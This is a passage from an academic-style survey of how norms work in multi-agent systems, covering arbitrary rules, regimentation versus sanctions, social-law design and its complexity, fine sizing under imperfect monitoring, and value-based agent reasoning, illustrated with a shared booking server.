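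Mistaken beliefs can have the same result. In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri (2006) connects unpopular norms with pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately dislike a norm but assume that the others support it.

A norm may also survive simply because newcomers learn it. In the simulations of *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents inferred the rules from what experienced agents did and complied with them, which sustained the rules without sanctions as the population changed. The experiments examined how agents learn the rules but did not address why they would want to comply. Such learning can preserve rules that no longer make sense. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) warns that a robot trained on old children's stories could keep alive parenting norms that people have since abandoned.

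Suppose the server's operator once required every agent to confirm a booking an hour in advance because the network lost messages. The network is now reliable, so the confirmations achieve nothing. An agent loses 0.1 units each time it confirms, but it loses 1 unit through complaints if it doesn't. Every agent therefore keeps confirming, and at 100 bookings a day the group wastes 10 units daily.

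This rule is a counterexample to the claim that norms persist because they benefit the group. It does not count against defining norms by their purpose, because a norm can have a purpose and fail to achieve it.

### Arbitrary norms as signals

Some norms seem never to have had a use. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) called these "silly rules" in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, though they stressed that the people who follow such rules do not find them silly. They defined a rule as important if obeying it directly benefits other agents, and as silly otherwise.

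Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took their example from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine hunting trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows but used only nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. Other Awá mock the one man who makes unusually long arrows with bright feathers, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village. The researchers took this reaction as evidence that the practices are norms and not just habits.

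They suggested that silly rules show members how reliably the group enforces its rules in general. Someone who wonders whether the group would punish a thief may rarely see a theft, but can see every day how the group treats breaches of the dress code.

In their simulation, 100 agents meet in random pairs. One agent in each pair is a potential victim and the other a bystander, while an outsider decides whether to break a rule. The outsider obeys if the bystander is a "punisher", an agent that punishes every violation, and otherwise breaks the rule. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 unit if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the outsider's choice doesn't affect the victim. Punishers signal that they are punishers, which slightly reduces their payoff at each meeting. Any agent can leave the group for good and receive 0 from then on.

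If a fraction θ of the agents are punishers, a victim's average payoff under an important rule is θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1. Ignoring the payoff lost to signalling, membership is therefore worthwhile only if θ is more than one half. The agents do not know θ, so they estimate it from the bystanders they meet.

Suppose θ, the true share of punishers, is 0.6. An agent whose past experience amounts to 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers has the correct estimate, and one more non-punisher lowers it only to 30/51, or 0.59. If the agent's evidence amounts to only 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers, its estimate is also 0.6, but one more non-punisher lowers it to 1.2/3, or 0.4. The agent may then leave a group that was worth staying in. Silly rules reduce this danger because they add meetings in which the agent can observe bystanders without risking a loss. If 90 per cent of meetings involve silly rules,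 an agent has on average nine such meetings for every one that involves an important rule.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups for each setting and obtained three main results:

- When θ was 0.6 and the agents were unsure of it, about 75 per cent of the groups with 90 per cent silly rules still existed after 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules did worse, and those that survived lost most of their members first.
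- When θ had really fallen to 0.4, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner. This was an advantage, because membership now cost more than it was worth.
- When θ was 0.6 and the agents were already confident of it, silly rules only imposed costs. As signalling became more expensive, groups with many silly rules shrank and collapsed more often than the others.

The benefit depends on the model's assumption that a punisher enforces every rule, which makes its reaction to one kind of violation evidence of how it would react to the other. Real groups may enforce some rules and neglect the rest. Suppose the agents on the server must put a colour tag on every booking message, though no program reads the tags. Anyone can see that a tag is missing, but an agent can hide an unused slot by running a dummy job in it. The group could then complain about every missing tag and never catch a hoarder,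 and a newcomer who judged the group by its response to missing tags would overestimate how well it enforces the rule against hoarding.

The model also includes the burden of signalling a readiness to punish, but not the burden of obeying. Obeying may well be the greater burden for the Awá, although it is unclear how much of their work on arrows is due to the silly rules.

### Arbitrary norms as practice

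Some of the same researchers later proposed a different benefit in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), arguing that silly rules give a group practice in enforcement. Their agents were small neural networks that started with random actions and learned by trial and error. Each population had twelve agents, eight of which foraged at a time for berries of 24 colours.

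A berry was worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, and starting 100 steps after an agent ate a berry of that colour, each berry it ate was worth only 1 point. By then the agent had eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one had poisoned it. Agents could also fire a "punishing beam" at each other, which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target.

Köster and colleagues compared three conditions:

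- With no rules, the beam was never profitable.
- With the important rule, an agent that ate a poisonous berry changed colour in the eyes of the others, and an agent that hit it with the beam made a net gain of 15 points.
- With the silly rule, the same happened to agents that ate the poisonous berry or one particular harmless berry.

Agents without rules never learned to avoid the poison, but agents in the other two conditions did. Köster and colleagues divided the training into ten periods and found, surprisingly, that groups with the silly rule, a harmless taboo, earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth than groups with only the important rule. The differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after a correction for ten comparisons. In later periods, groups with the silly rule did not have significantly higher total earnings.

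Their explanation is based on the order in which the agents learned. The agents first stopped hitting those that had broken no taboo, then became good at hitting those that had, and only then learned to avoid the forbidden berries, because avoiding them benefits an agent only once others punish reliably. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever taboo it has broken, so a second taboo gives the agents more practice at punishing. But to comply, an agent has to learn to recognise each forbidden berry separately.

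To check this, the researchers placed single agents in an empty room with one object. Agents that had trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish an offender and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. Populations that punished most in early training tended to spend less time poisoned later. This correlation was strong in the 15 populations with only the important rule (−0.79), but weak enough to be due to chance in the 15 with the silly rule (−0.39).

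Practice lowers the group's total score. A correct punishment gives the punisher 15 points and takes 35 from the offender, a net loss of 20. Poison reduces an agent's score by 3 points per berry, so a punishment has to prevent about seven poisoned meals to make up for that loss.

The experiment did not establish that a useless rule is better than a useful one. Köster and colleagues did not test a second poisonous berry with its own taboo, which would also have given the agents extra practice, or staged violations, which might have. Their "important rule" was also not important by the 2018 definition, because the berries were so plentiful that agents did not compete for them, and a poisoned agent harmed only itself. The rule for the server is a harder case, because an agent that releases a slot gives up 3 units for the benefit of others.

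The researchers had also fixed the taboos in advance and rewarded the agents for punishing offenders. They acknowledged that higher payoffs in a simulation do not justify concluding that silly rules evolved in human societies because they raised payoffs.

*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) investigates whether people who watch others punish certain violations infer general rules of enforcement and apply them to new kinds of violation. A positive answer would only partly support the 2022 explanation, because these people would be transferring judgement about when to punish, whereas the berry agents transferred the skill of hitting a target. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), which concerns AI systems that work alongside people, also cites the berry study.

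The practice effect may matter less for newer agents that run on language models. Their training data includes a great deal of text about rules and penalties, so they do not have to discover punishment from scratch. Signals of enforcement could still be useful to them, since an agent cannot learn from training how strictly the group it has just joined applies its rules.

### Whether a functional claim can be refuted

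*Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, a 2021 draft of the berry study, called silly rules "a puzzle for functionalist accounts of norms" and offered "a new kind of functional explanation". The published article describes only a "mechanism". This more cautious word avoids the old suspicion that no evidence could refute a functional explanation.

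The suspicion is justified if the claim is that every norm has some function. When a norm has no direct use, a defender of this claim can suggest that it provides practice. If the group turns out not to need practice, the norm may be a signal of enforcement or, as Köster and colleagues also mention, an easy way to show membership. No observation could show the claim to be false, because a defender can always propose another function. The claim may be useful as advice to keep looking for functions, but it provides no information about norms.

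Claims about a particular function are different, because they predict when a norm should help and when it should not. If silly rules work as signals, they should help groups whose members are unsure about enforcement and burden settled groups. If they work as practice, they should help while agents are still learning to punish, and help more when the important rule is harder to learn without punishment. Köster and colleagues tested the last prediction in 2020 by varying the number of berry colours and the delay before the poison took effect. The benefit tended to be larger in the harder settings, but it did not rise steadily. They also expected the benefit to grow with the number of players, but it was largest with eight, not nine or ten.

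Suppose the server's operator claims that the colour tags make agents more likely to report hoarders. The operator could run three sets of simulated servers, one with no tags, one with the tag rule, and one with no tags but a public log of penalties. If agents report 40 per cent of hoarded slots both with and without the tags, the claim is false. If reporting rises to 55 per cent with the tags and 56 per cent with the log, the tags work, but the operator can get the same effect without asking agents to obey an otherwise pointless rule.

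A further experiment would be needed to find out whether the tag rule persists because of this effect. The operator could add the log to the servers that already have tags, and check that the tags no longer make any difference to reporting. If the agents still complained about missing tags as much as before, month after month, that would count against the claim that the rule persists because it helps to catch hoarders. Someone could still propose another function for the tags, but would have to say in advance what result would refute the proposal.

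## How a norm produces its effect

A release rule shortens waits only if it changes what the agents do. The booking software could prevent agents from keeping idle slots, the operator could fine agents that keep them, or the agents could come to care about releasing idle slots. The rule has the same purpose in all three cases, but it requires different amounts of resources and fails in different ways.

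### Actions, outcomes and preferences

In *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems*, Bench-Capon finds three ways to change behaviour in Ullmann-Margalit's story of two machine gunners. If both stay at their posts, they may hold off the enemy, but each does better by running, whatever the other does. If both run, the enemy captures them. The army can chain the gunners to their guns, which removes the option of running. It can shoot deserters, which changes the outcome of running. Or it can teach soldiers to prefer death to dishonour, which changes what they want.

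In Bench-Capon's main example, two trains travel in opposite directions around a circular line. Their tracks are separate except in one narrow tunnel, where they crash if both are inside at once. Each train is either away from the tunnel, waiting to enter it or inside it, so the two together have nine possible states. At each step, a train can move or stay where it is.

One norm that prevents crashes gives priority to the westbound train. Neither train may stop in the tunnel, and the eastbound train may enter only when the westbound train is away. A designer could put this norm into effect in three ways:

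- **Removing actions.** The signalling system makes it impossible for the eastbound train to enter at the wrong time. On a diagram of the states and the moves between them, the forbidden moves disappear.
- **Changing outcomes.** The eastbound train can still enter, but another agent then fines it. The diagram grows, because it now needs the agent that imposes fines and the states that follow a fine.
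- **Changing preferences.** The states and moves stay the same, but each move carries a label for the values it promotes or demotes. Moving promotes progress, and a crash demotes safety. The norm adds a third value, compliance, and a train that ranks compliance above progress will wait.

Bench-Capon calls the first of these "enforcement", a word that most of the field keeps for the second.

The norm also forbids some moves that would not cause a crash. The eastbound train can safely enter at the moment the westbound train leaves, but it cannot know what the other train will do at that moment, so the norm has to forbid a move that is often safe. Bench-Capon thinks this is the main reason norms usually forbid actions, although their aim is to prevent a state of affairs. The eastbound train must also be able to tell when the westbound train is away. On a long circuit it may rarely see the other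 train, so a rule that looked reasonable on the diagram could keep it waiting for hours.

Bench-Capon's third category includes a case that does not belong there. Suppose both trains care more about safety than about progress. Without a norm, neither will risk entering the tunnel. Once both know the priority rule and expect each other to follow it, the westbound train goes first and the eastbound train follows. The rule has changed what each train expects the other to do but not what either prefers, which is arguably a fourth way for a norm to work.

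On the server, an owner might program an agent to count a breach of the release rule as a loss of 4 units. The agent would then lose more than it gained by keeping a spare slot, even if nobody was watching. But the operator cannot write values into agents that other people built, and so has to rely mostly on the first two methods.

### The ticket barrier and the ticket inspector

The first two methods correspond to regimentation, which blocks violations in advance, and enforcement, which responds to them. In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues credit the distinction to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, who drew it in the early 1990s. A bank can regiment its own records so that no account goes below zero, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds.

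Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, wrote a small program for a railway station that fines one offence and prevents, or regiments, another. If a passenger agent enters the platform without a ticket, the program records a violation and imposes a fine of 10 euros. If the agent then tries to board a train without a ticket, the program computes that the result would be a state marked as unacceptable and does not carry out the action. To fine boarding without a ticket instead of preventing it, a programmer would only have to replace that mark with an ordinary violation and add a fine.

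Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a method between the two, in which the system lets an action happen, checks the result and reverses it if necessary. Suppose a norm forbids throwing a six. A system can block sixes in advance only by blocking every throw, but if it can undo throws, it needs to cancel only the sixes. Booking software could likewise cancel a booking that turns out to break a rule.

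A barrier at one station and an inspector at another might keep out the same number of people who have not paid. If a norm were anything that keeps non-payers off trains, the barrier would be a norm. A functional account avoids this result only because it also requires that agents be able to violate a norm. That requirement is not about function, so it needs a separate defence.

Noriega and colleagues argue that a constraint an agent cannot violate looks less like a norm than like a physical law, such as the conservation of energy. An agent has no alternative to following such a law, so its behaviour does not count as compliance. A ticket barrier influences decisions, since some people buy tickets because of it, but it does so by removing the option of travelling without one. A ticket inspector leaves that option open and gives passengers a reason not to take it.

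A second defence says that the barrier and the inspector do not have quite the same function. A paramedic without a ticket can explain the emergency to an inspector but not to a barrier. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that designers can list every desirable and undesirable situation only in small, controlled environments. Elsewhere an agent sometimes acts responsibly by breaking a rule, as when a robot guide dog ignores the command "forward" because a car is running a red light. Disobedience can also show that a rule needs to change. Slavkovik and colleagues would therefore have the authorities waive the sanction for justified exceptions. The authorities would sanction civil disobedience, ordinary violations and trolling, but of these, they would record only civil disobedience as a reason for possible reform. A perfect barrier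 prevents all four kinds of disobedience, and so removes the evidence that a rule needs to change. Slavkovik and colleagues worry that as people's activities move online, it is tempting to regiment them simply because doing so is easier there.

These are good reasons to leave many violations possible, but they do not prove that a rule must be violable to count as a norm. Some rules have no sensible exceptions. If two jobs would corrupt each other's data by writing to the same memory, the operator loses nothing by making that impossible. *Governing Governance* (2017) claims only that hard constraints are not always possible, or in the interests of the agents and the system.

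If taken strictly, the condition also has the awkward consequence that the duty to buy a ticket would end when the station installed a perfect barrier and return whenever the barrier jammed open. Grossi and colleagues' approach avoids this by separating a norm from its implementation. The norm is that only ticket holders may enter. The barrier and the inspector are two ways to implement it, so the station can replace one with the other without changing the norm.

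A station's ticket barrier is not itself a norm, but it may enforce one. Whether the station has a norm about tickets depends on whether staff would still treat people who walked through without a ticket as offenders if the barrier jammed open. Similarly, if a software agent exploits a bug to make a double booking and the operator penalises it, the ban on double bookings was a norm as well as a feature of the program. "Able to violate" must therefore mean able in circumstances that could arise, even if the agent cannot violate the norm today.

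### Useful social laws

The priority rule for the trains prevents crashes, but it only forbids stopping in the tunnel, not at the entrance. The westbound train could therefore wait at the entrance forever, and the eastbound train would never be allowed in. A good set of restrictions must also leave agents able to reach their goals.

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, made this requirement exact. They had in mind projects such as a Stanford plan to fill a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. A single programmer could not control them all, and robots that had to negotiate at every corner would get little done. A social law, such as "keep to the right", makes most of this negotiation unnecessary.

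In this model, a social law is a set of constraints, each pairing an action with the condition under which it is prohibited. A transition function T takes an agent's state, its action and the law in force, and returns the set of states the agent may end up in. The set can contain several states because the result may depend on what other agents do. A stricter law can shrink the set by prohibiting some of those agents' actions. A legal plan assigns to every state an action that the law allows in that state.

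The designer then chooses the important states, which Shoham and Tennenholtz call focal states. A law is useful if, for any two focal states s₁ and s₂, there is a legal plan that reaches s₂ in every execution that starts in s₁. An agent can therefore get from any focal state to any other, whatever the other law-abiding agents do.

Suppose two agents share a server that only one can use at a time. At the start of each hour, an agent without the server can request it or do nothing, and an agent with the server can keep it or leave. If both agents request it, the software tosses a coin. An agent's state is "out", "refused" (it requested the server last hour and didn't get it) or "in". The focal states are "out" and "in".

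- With no law, an agent may request the slot every hour and be refused every time, because the other agent keeps it. No plan guarantees that it gets in, so having no law is not useful.
- A law against requesting the slot prevents all conflict, but nobody can get in. This is not useful either.
- A law against keeping the slot for a second hour is useful. An agent that loses the coin toss asks again an hour later. The winner then has to leave, so the second request succeeds. To get from "in" to "out", an agent only has to leave.

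With a third agent, the last law is no longer useful, because two agents could take turns winning the toss forever while the third waits. The law becomes useful again if an agent that leaves must also sit out the following hour. The other two can then each get in ahead of the waiting agent once, but neither can return in time to do so again.

These laws were easy to find, but Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed law is useful, but a quick way to find one would also give quick solutions to thousands of other problems for which no quick solution is known. "Quick" here means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

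The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into the search for a useful law. The task in 3-SAT is to make each variable true or false so that every clause on a list holds. Each clause offers three alternatives, such as "x or y or not-z". Shoham and Tennenholtz build an agent that has to pass from state 1 to state 2 and so on, with one step for each clause. Each alternative in a clause is an action that might take the agent forward, but the action "x" works only if the law prohibits "not-x", and vice versa. For every variable the agent relies on, the law must therefore prohibit one action and allow the other, which corresponds to making the variable true or false. The law is useful exactly when these assignments satisfy every clause. With 30 variables, there are more than a billion possible combinations.

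A designer needs to find a law only once, before the system starts, so the result is less discouraging than it sounds. The search is also quick in some special cases, for example when an agent's state consists of separate components, such as a robot's position and the angle of its arm, and each component has few settings and is subject to only a few laws.

A person who knows the domain can also write good laws by hand. Shoham and Tennenholtz did so for robots on an n × n grid. Their first law made every robot follow one fixed, snaking route through all the cells. This prevented collisions, but on a 100 × 100 grid a robot could need 9,999 moves to reach the cell behind it. Their second law laid out one-way streets, gave priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and prescribed a more complicated procedure inside each block. It relied on robots being able to sense their immediate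 neighbours and on the grid being large compared with the number of robots. Under this law, a trip that would take n steps on an empty grid took at most about 3n.

### Laws with as few bans as possible

A useful law can be stricter than it needs to be. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) therefore looked for useful laws with as few constraints as possible, to leave agents the most freedom to adapt when their abilities or goals change. In *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, Shi and Naumov (2025) pursue the same aim in a simpler setting, where all agents act once, at the same time, and some combinations of actions are prohibited outcomes. A law is a set of banned actions. "Useful" has a different meaning here: a law is useful if no prohibited outcome can occur when every agent obeys it.

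Suppose three factories, A, B and C, must each dump waste in a river once every three days, and the fish die if all three dump on the same day. A law that gives each factory its own day bans six actions, because each factory must avoid two days. A law with only three bans is also useful if it keeps A from dumping on the first day, B on the second and C on the third. If the government drops any of these three bans, the law stops being useful.

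Shi and Naumov also define a weaker kind of law, called gap-free, which guarantees that at least one agent is responsible for any prohibited outcome. An agent is legally responsible if it broke the law. If nobody did, an agent is counterfactually responsible if it had a lawful action that would have prevented the outcome, whatever the other law-abiding agents did. For the factories, it is enough to ban A from dumping on the first day. B and C can then each keep the fish alive by dumping on that day. If all three dump on the second day, nobody has broken the law, but B and C are both responsible. The factories remain free to negotiate a better schedule, but they risk killing the fish if they fail.

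To find the smallest useful law, Shi and Naumov draw a point for each action and a loop around each set of actions that together produce a prohibited outcome. A useful law must ban at least one action in every loop. Finding the smallest such law is the vertex cover problem for hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Suppose job 1 overloads the server when it runs alongside job 2 or job 3. A law banning jobs 2 and 3 is useful, and removing either ban would allow an overload, but banning job 1 alone would also prevent every overload. Checking that a law has no superfluous bans is easy, but finding the useful law with the fewest bans is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

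A quick approximate method finds a law with at most k times as many bans as necessary, where k is the number of agents. Shi and Naumov show that guaranteeing a factor below k by any fixed amount is itself NP-hard, if a widely used conjecture in complexity theory holds. For the twenty agents this guarantee is weak, since the method might return a hundred bans when five would be enough.

### Norms as changes to a game

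All these laws work only if the agents obey them. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledged this assumption in 1995 and asked how vulnerable a society would be to rogue agents. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that some laws may be irrational to follow when different designers build the agents. The release rule is one such law, because an agent gives up 3 units each time it complies. Shi and Naumov also leave incentives out of their model.

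Mechanism design, a branch of economics, instead treats agents as self-interested players and looks for rules under which their own choices lead to the result the designer wants. Grossi and colleagues apply this idea by treating each way of implementing a norm as an operation that turns one game into another. Regimentation deletes the moves that lead to violations. Perfect enforcement, as they call it, keeps every move but changes the payoffs so that the best lawful result is worth more to the agent than any violation. A third operation adds a new player, the enforcer, who moves last and decides whether to punish or reward.

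The server's operator has to take twenty finished agents as they are, so the operator's task is closer to equilibrium design than to mechanism design. A mechanism designer has to supply the game, according to *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (2023). In equilibrium design, the game already exists and the designer can only adjust it. *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (2021) describes a designer who leaves the players' goals and available actions unchanged and offers incentives to reach or avoid certain states.

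The game-theoretic view makes it possible to calculate whether a norm will work, but it does not distinguish a fine from a price of the same size. Grossi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address how norms motivate agents from within.

### How large a fine must be

Bench-Capon distinguishes three aims a fine can have. It can be a fee that suits both sides, as when a library would rather have the money than an unborrowed book. It can compensate the authority, as parking fines do, even though drivers resent them. Or it can deter, when no payment would make up for the harm, as with a train crash. A deterrent fine must be larger if violators may escape detection.

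On the server a spare slot is worth 3 units to the agent that keeps it. Let p be the probability that the operator detects this, and f the fine. On average, an agent that keeps the slot gains 3 − pf. Releasing the slot is better if this is less than zero, so the fine must satisfy

f > 3/p

If detection is certain, any fine above 3 is enough to deter a violation. With a detection probability of 0.2 the fine must exceed 15, and with 0.1 it must exceed 30. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, describe a design whose agents make this calculation explicitly, comparing the expected value of conforming with that of violating, given the loss from a sanction and the chance of detection.

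The formula assumes that an agent cares only about its average gain, that it can pay the fine, and that the fine does not weaken any moral motive for complying. The second assumption often fails. If each owner has left a deposit of 20 units and can lose no more than that, a fine of 30 takes only 20, which deters nobody when the detection probability is 0.1.

Larger fines can also deter violations that benefit the group. Each kept slot harms the other agents by 5 units. With a detection probability of 0.2, a fine of 25 averages 5 units per violation, which equals that harm. Ordinary agents then release their slots, but an agent with an urgent job, for which a spare slot is worth 8, keeps it, and the group is 3 units better off. A fine of 50 would stop that agent too. Regimentation would have the same drawback, because it also prevents violations that benefit the group.

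Grossi and colleagues add that an excessive punishment leaves nothing to prevent further violations. If the penalty for hoarding one slot is permanent exclusion, an agent that has already hoarded one might as well hoard as many as it can until somebody notices.

### Monitors that make mistakes or need paying

If agents can violate norms, someone has to monitor them for violations. Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith survey work on this task in *Monitoring norms*. Some researchers assume a central monitor, while others assume a group of monitors that share observations. Some assume that monitors see only part of what happens, and others assume that monitors make errors.

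A monitor that misses violations lowers p. One that accuses the innocent causes a different problem, quite apart from what would count as legal proof. Let q be the probability that an agent is fined although it released its slot. Complying now costs qf on average, so the fine deters only if 3 − pf < −qf, which gives

f > 3/(p − q)

| Detection probability (p) | Probability of a wrongful fine (q) | Fine must exceed | Average cost of wrongful fines per released slot, at that level |
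|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 30 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 60 | 3 |

If all twenty agents release their slots, each is 2 units better off than if all had kept them. Wrongful fines that cost 1 unit per slot use up half of this benefit. If they cost 3 units, every agent would be better off without the rule, unless the operator returned the money. The same is true whenever q is more than 40 per cent of p. If q is as large as p, no fine gives an agent a reason to comply, because the agent is as likely to be fined when it complies as when it does not.

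Monitoring also takes effort. Suppose one agent acts as monitor, loses 1 unit for each slot it checks and keeps any fine it collects. A check always reveals a hoarder, and the fine is 15. If nobody hoards, the monitor only loses by checking, so it stops, and hoarding becomes profitable again. The two sides are in balance only when the monitor checks 20 per cent of the slots and the other agents keep 1 spare slot in 15. The checking rate makes the agents indifferent between keeping and releasing slots, and the keeping rate makes the monitor indifferent between checking and not checking. With a fine of 30, the monitor checks 10 per cent and the agents keep 1 slot in 30, so larger fines make hoarding rarer but never eliminate it.

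*Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) gives a general result of this kind for systems in which agents monitor one another in return for a form of token money. If agents break a norm deliberately, when they gain by it, no equilibrium has perfect enforcement, but a designer can make the probability of a violation as small as desired. If violations are inadvertent, perfect enforcement is possible. In simulations, these results held in systems with as few as 1,000 agents, still fifty times as many as share the server.

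The operator could pay the monitor a fixed wage instead, but the monitor might then take the wage and check nothing. A rule requiring monitors to do their job is another norm that has to be implemented. In an example from Yan and colleagues' programming language for norms, an agent, Alice, has three seconds to complete a task. If she fails, another agent, Bob, has two seconds to fine her. If Bob fails, the penalty is removal from the system, which somebody or something else has to carry out.

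Grossi and colleagues conclude that this series of norms has no end unless the last level is regimented or automatic. They also mention a proposal that enforcers watch one another, which works only if they don't collude. The server's software could automatically remove a negligent monitor, but only for failures it can detect, such as a late report. It would not detect that the monitor had mistaken a dummy job for a real one.

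## Norms modelled on morality

On the moral model, a norm promotes values that the agents already share. According to Balke and colleagues, in the volume edited by Andrighetto and colleagues, an agent that breaks the norm goes against its own values, and this serves in place of punishment. Such a norm needs no barrier, monitor or fine, but it requires agents to represent values internally.

### Why goals are not enough

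Most hand-programmed agents that reason about goals follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design. The agent has a set of beliefs about its surroundings and a set of desires, or possible goals. It picks out the desires it can achieve in the current situation, commits to one or more as intentions, and plans how to carry them out. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, object that a BDI agent can explain why a desire is active at a given moment but not why it has that desire at all.

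A programmer could add "release idle slots" to an agent's desires. The agent would then usually obey the rule, but it could not recognise an exception, because nothing in its program connects the goal with the agents that are waiting. It would release a slot it was keeping in case of an overrun even at three in the morning, when no other agent wants the slot. Balke and colleagues add that BDI agents have no built-in social attitudes, and they propose values as the link between an agent's private goals and its society.

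A value here is a broad purpose, such as fairness, safety or wealth, that gives an agent a reason to prefer one situation to another. To be guided by a moral norm, an agent needs a set of values, a way to tell which actions promote or demote them, and a ranking for when they conflict.

### Choosing an action by its values

Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, turn this into a procedure. Each argument for an action has the same form: in the current circumstances, the agent should perform the action, which will lead to new circumstances, achieve a goal and promote a value. The new circumstances include everything that changes. The goal is the change the agent wants, and the value is why the agent wants it.

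Suppose it is half past one, and agent A has an urgent job on the server that should finish by two but may overrun. A also holds the two o'clock slot, for which it has no other job, and agent B is waiting for a slot. The release rule forbids A to keep the slot as insurance. A's reasoning has three stages:

1. A formulates the problem by mapping the possible situations and the moves between them. Each move combines an action by A with an action by B. If A releases the slot and B requests it, B's job runs at two. If A releases it and B does not request it, A can book it again. If A keeps it, B waits. A labels each move with the values it promotes or demotes. Giving the slot to B promotes fairness but puts reliability at risk, which here means finishing the owner's work on time. Keeping the slot promotes reliability and demotes fairness.
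2. A establishes the facts, namely which of these situations it is in and what B is likely to do.
3. A constructs arguments for and against each action, and uses its ranking of values to choose between them.

One argument is that A should keep the slot because the job may overrun. Keeping it gives the job time to finish, which promotes reliability. The other argument is that A should release the slot because B is waiting for it and A has no plans to use it. Releasing it lets B's job start, which promotes fairness. The arguments attack each other because A cannot do both. An attack succeeds unless the agent ranks the value behind the attacked argument above the value behind the attacking one.

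A releases the slot if it ranks fairness above reliability, but keeps the slot and breaks the rule if it ranks reliability higher. Two agents with the same information and two values can both reason correctly and reach opposite decisions.

Before it acts, A can test each argument against a list of seventeen critical questions. Some are about whether the facts or the map are right, such as whether the job is likely to overrun and whether B is sure to request the slot. Others are about alternatives. If A can save the job's progress at two and resume at three without missing its deadline, it can release the slot and still be reliable, so the ranking no longer matters.

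The question about B is hard to answer when other people built B. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning* offers a method that uses only the reasoning agent's own beliefs and preferences, so it suits a system of opaque agents.

So far the release rule has not affected A's choice. A designer can add compliance as a third value, as in the train example, but A may still make the same choice. Bench-Capon and Modgil compare values in pairs and consider only the highest-ranked value that each action promotes. An agent that ranks reliability first will therefore keep the slot even though fairness and compliance both favour releasing it.

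The method also does not account for how much is at stake, although Bench-Capon and Modgil mention degrees of promotion as a possible extension. Suppose the job has a 1 per cent chance of overrunning, and A would lose 8 units if it did. The spare slot is then worth 0.08 units to A, and the other agents lose 5 units if A keeps it, but A will still keep it if it ranks reliability first.

### Which ranking is moral

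The procedure works with any ranking, including a selfish one. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, therefore distinguish what an agent ought to do out of prudence from what it morally ought to do. Bench-Capon and Modgil restate their criterion that a moral agent does not prefer a less important value for itself to a more important one for somebody else.

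Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper serves as a test case for the criterion. In this version, the ant spends the summer growing food while the grasshopper plays. In winter, the grasshopper will die unless the ant gives it some of the surplus, which the ant would otherwise eat at a feast. By the criterion, the ant must give, because the grasshopper's life matters more than the ant's pleasure. But if ants always give, grasshoppers have little reason to work, and a norm against playing all summer is likely to collapse.

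Bench-Capon and Modgil therefore add justice as a value. If the ant ranks justice above the grasshopper's life, it may refuse. They then add mercy, which supports giving if it ranks above justice, and suggest a compromise norm under which the ant must meet the first request but no later ones.

The example shows that a designer can easily justify a norm by adding a value, much as a defender of functional explanations can always propose another function. The procedure makes the reasons for a norm explicit, so others can dispute them, but it does not establish which values are right or how they should be ranked.

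### Agents that do not share the values

Balke and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that lacks the relevant value does not act against its own values when it breaks the norm. People's moral norms do not depend on agreement. Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, point out that a person can hold a moral norm that nobody they know shares, and still judge others by it. Their example is the old Dutch norm that women should stay at home with the children, which some religious groups kept defending on moral grounds against feminists who rejected it.

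Such judgements have no effect on a software agent whose program ignores them, and with some agents a rule can even make matters worse. Bench-Capon mentions adolescents who find breaking a law attractive in itself.

Two agents may also use the same word for different values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2016), in *States, goals and values*, extend their scheme to record disagreements over what counts as promoting a value. For example, one agent may think it fair to give a free slot to whoever asks first, and another to whoever has waited longest.

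A designer who does control the agents can build in a moral motive more simply, as a number. Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, gave simulated vehicles at a road junction a form of guilt, a word they use only as a metaphor. If vehicle i has the right of way over vehicle j, each time it insists on going first it loses

β × max(fⱼ − fᵢ − c, 0)

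where fⱼ and fᵢ are the costs that the two have borne so far, such as delay, c is the inequality that i tolerates, and β, between 0 and 1, is its tendency to feel guilt.

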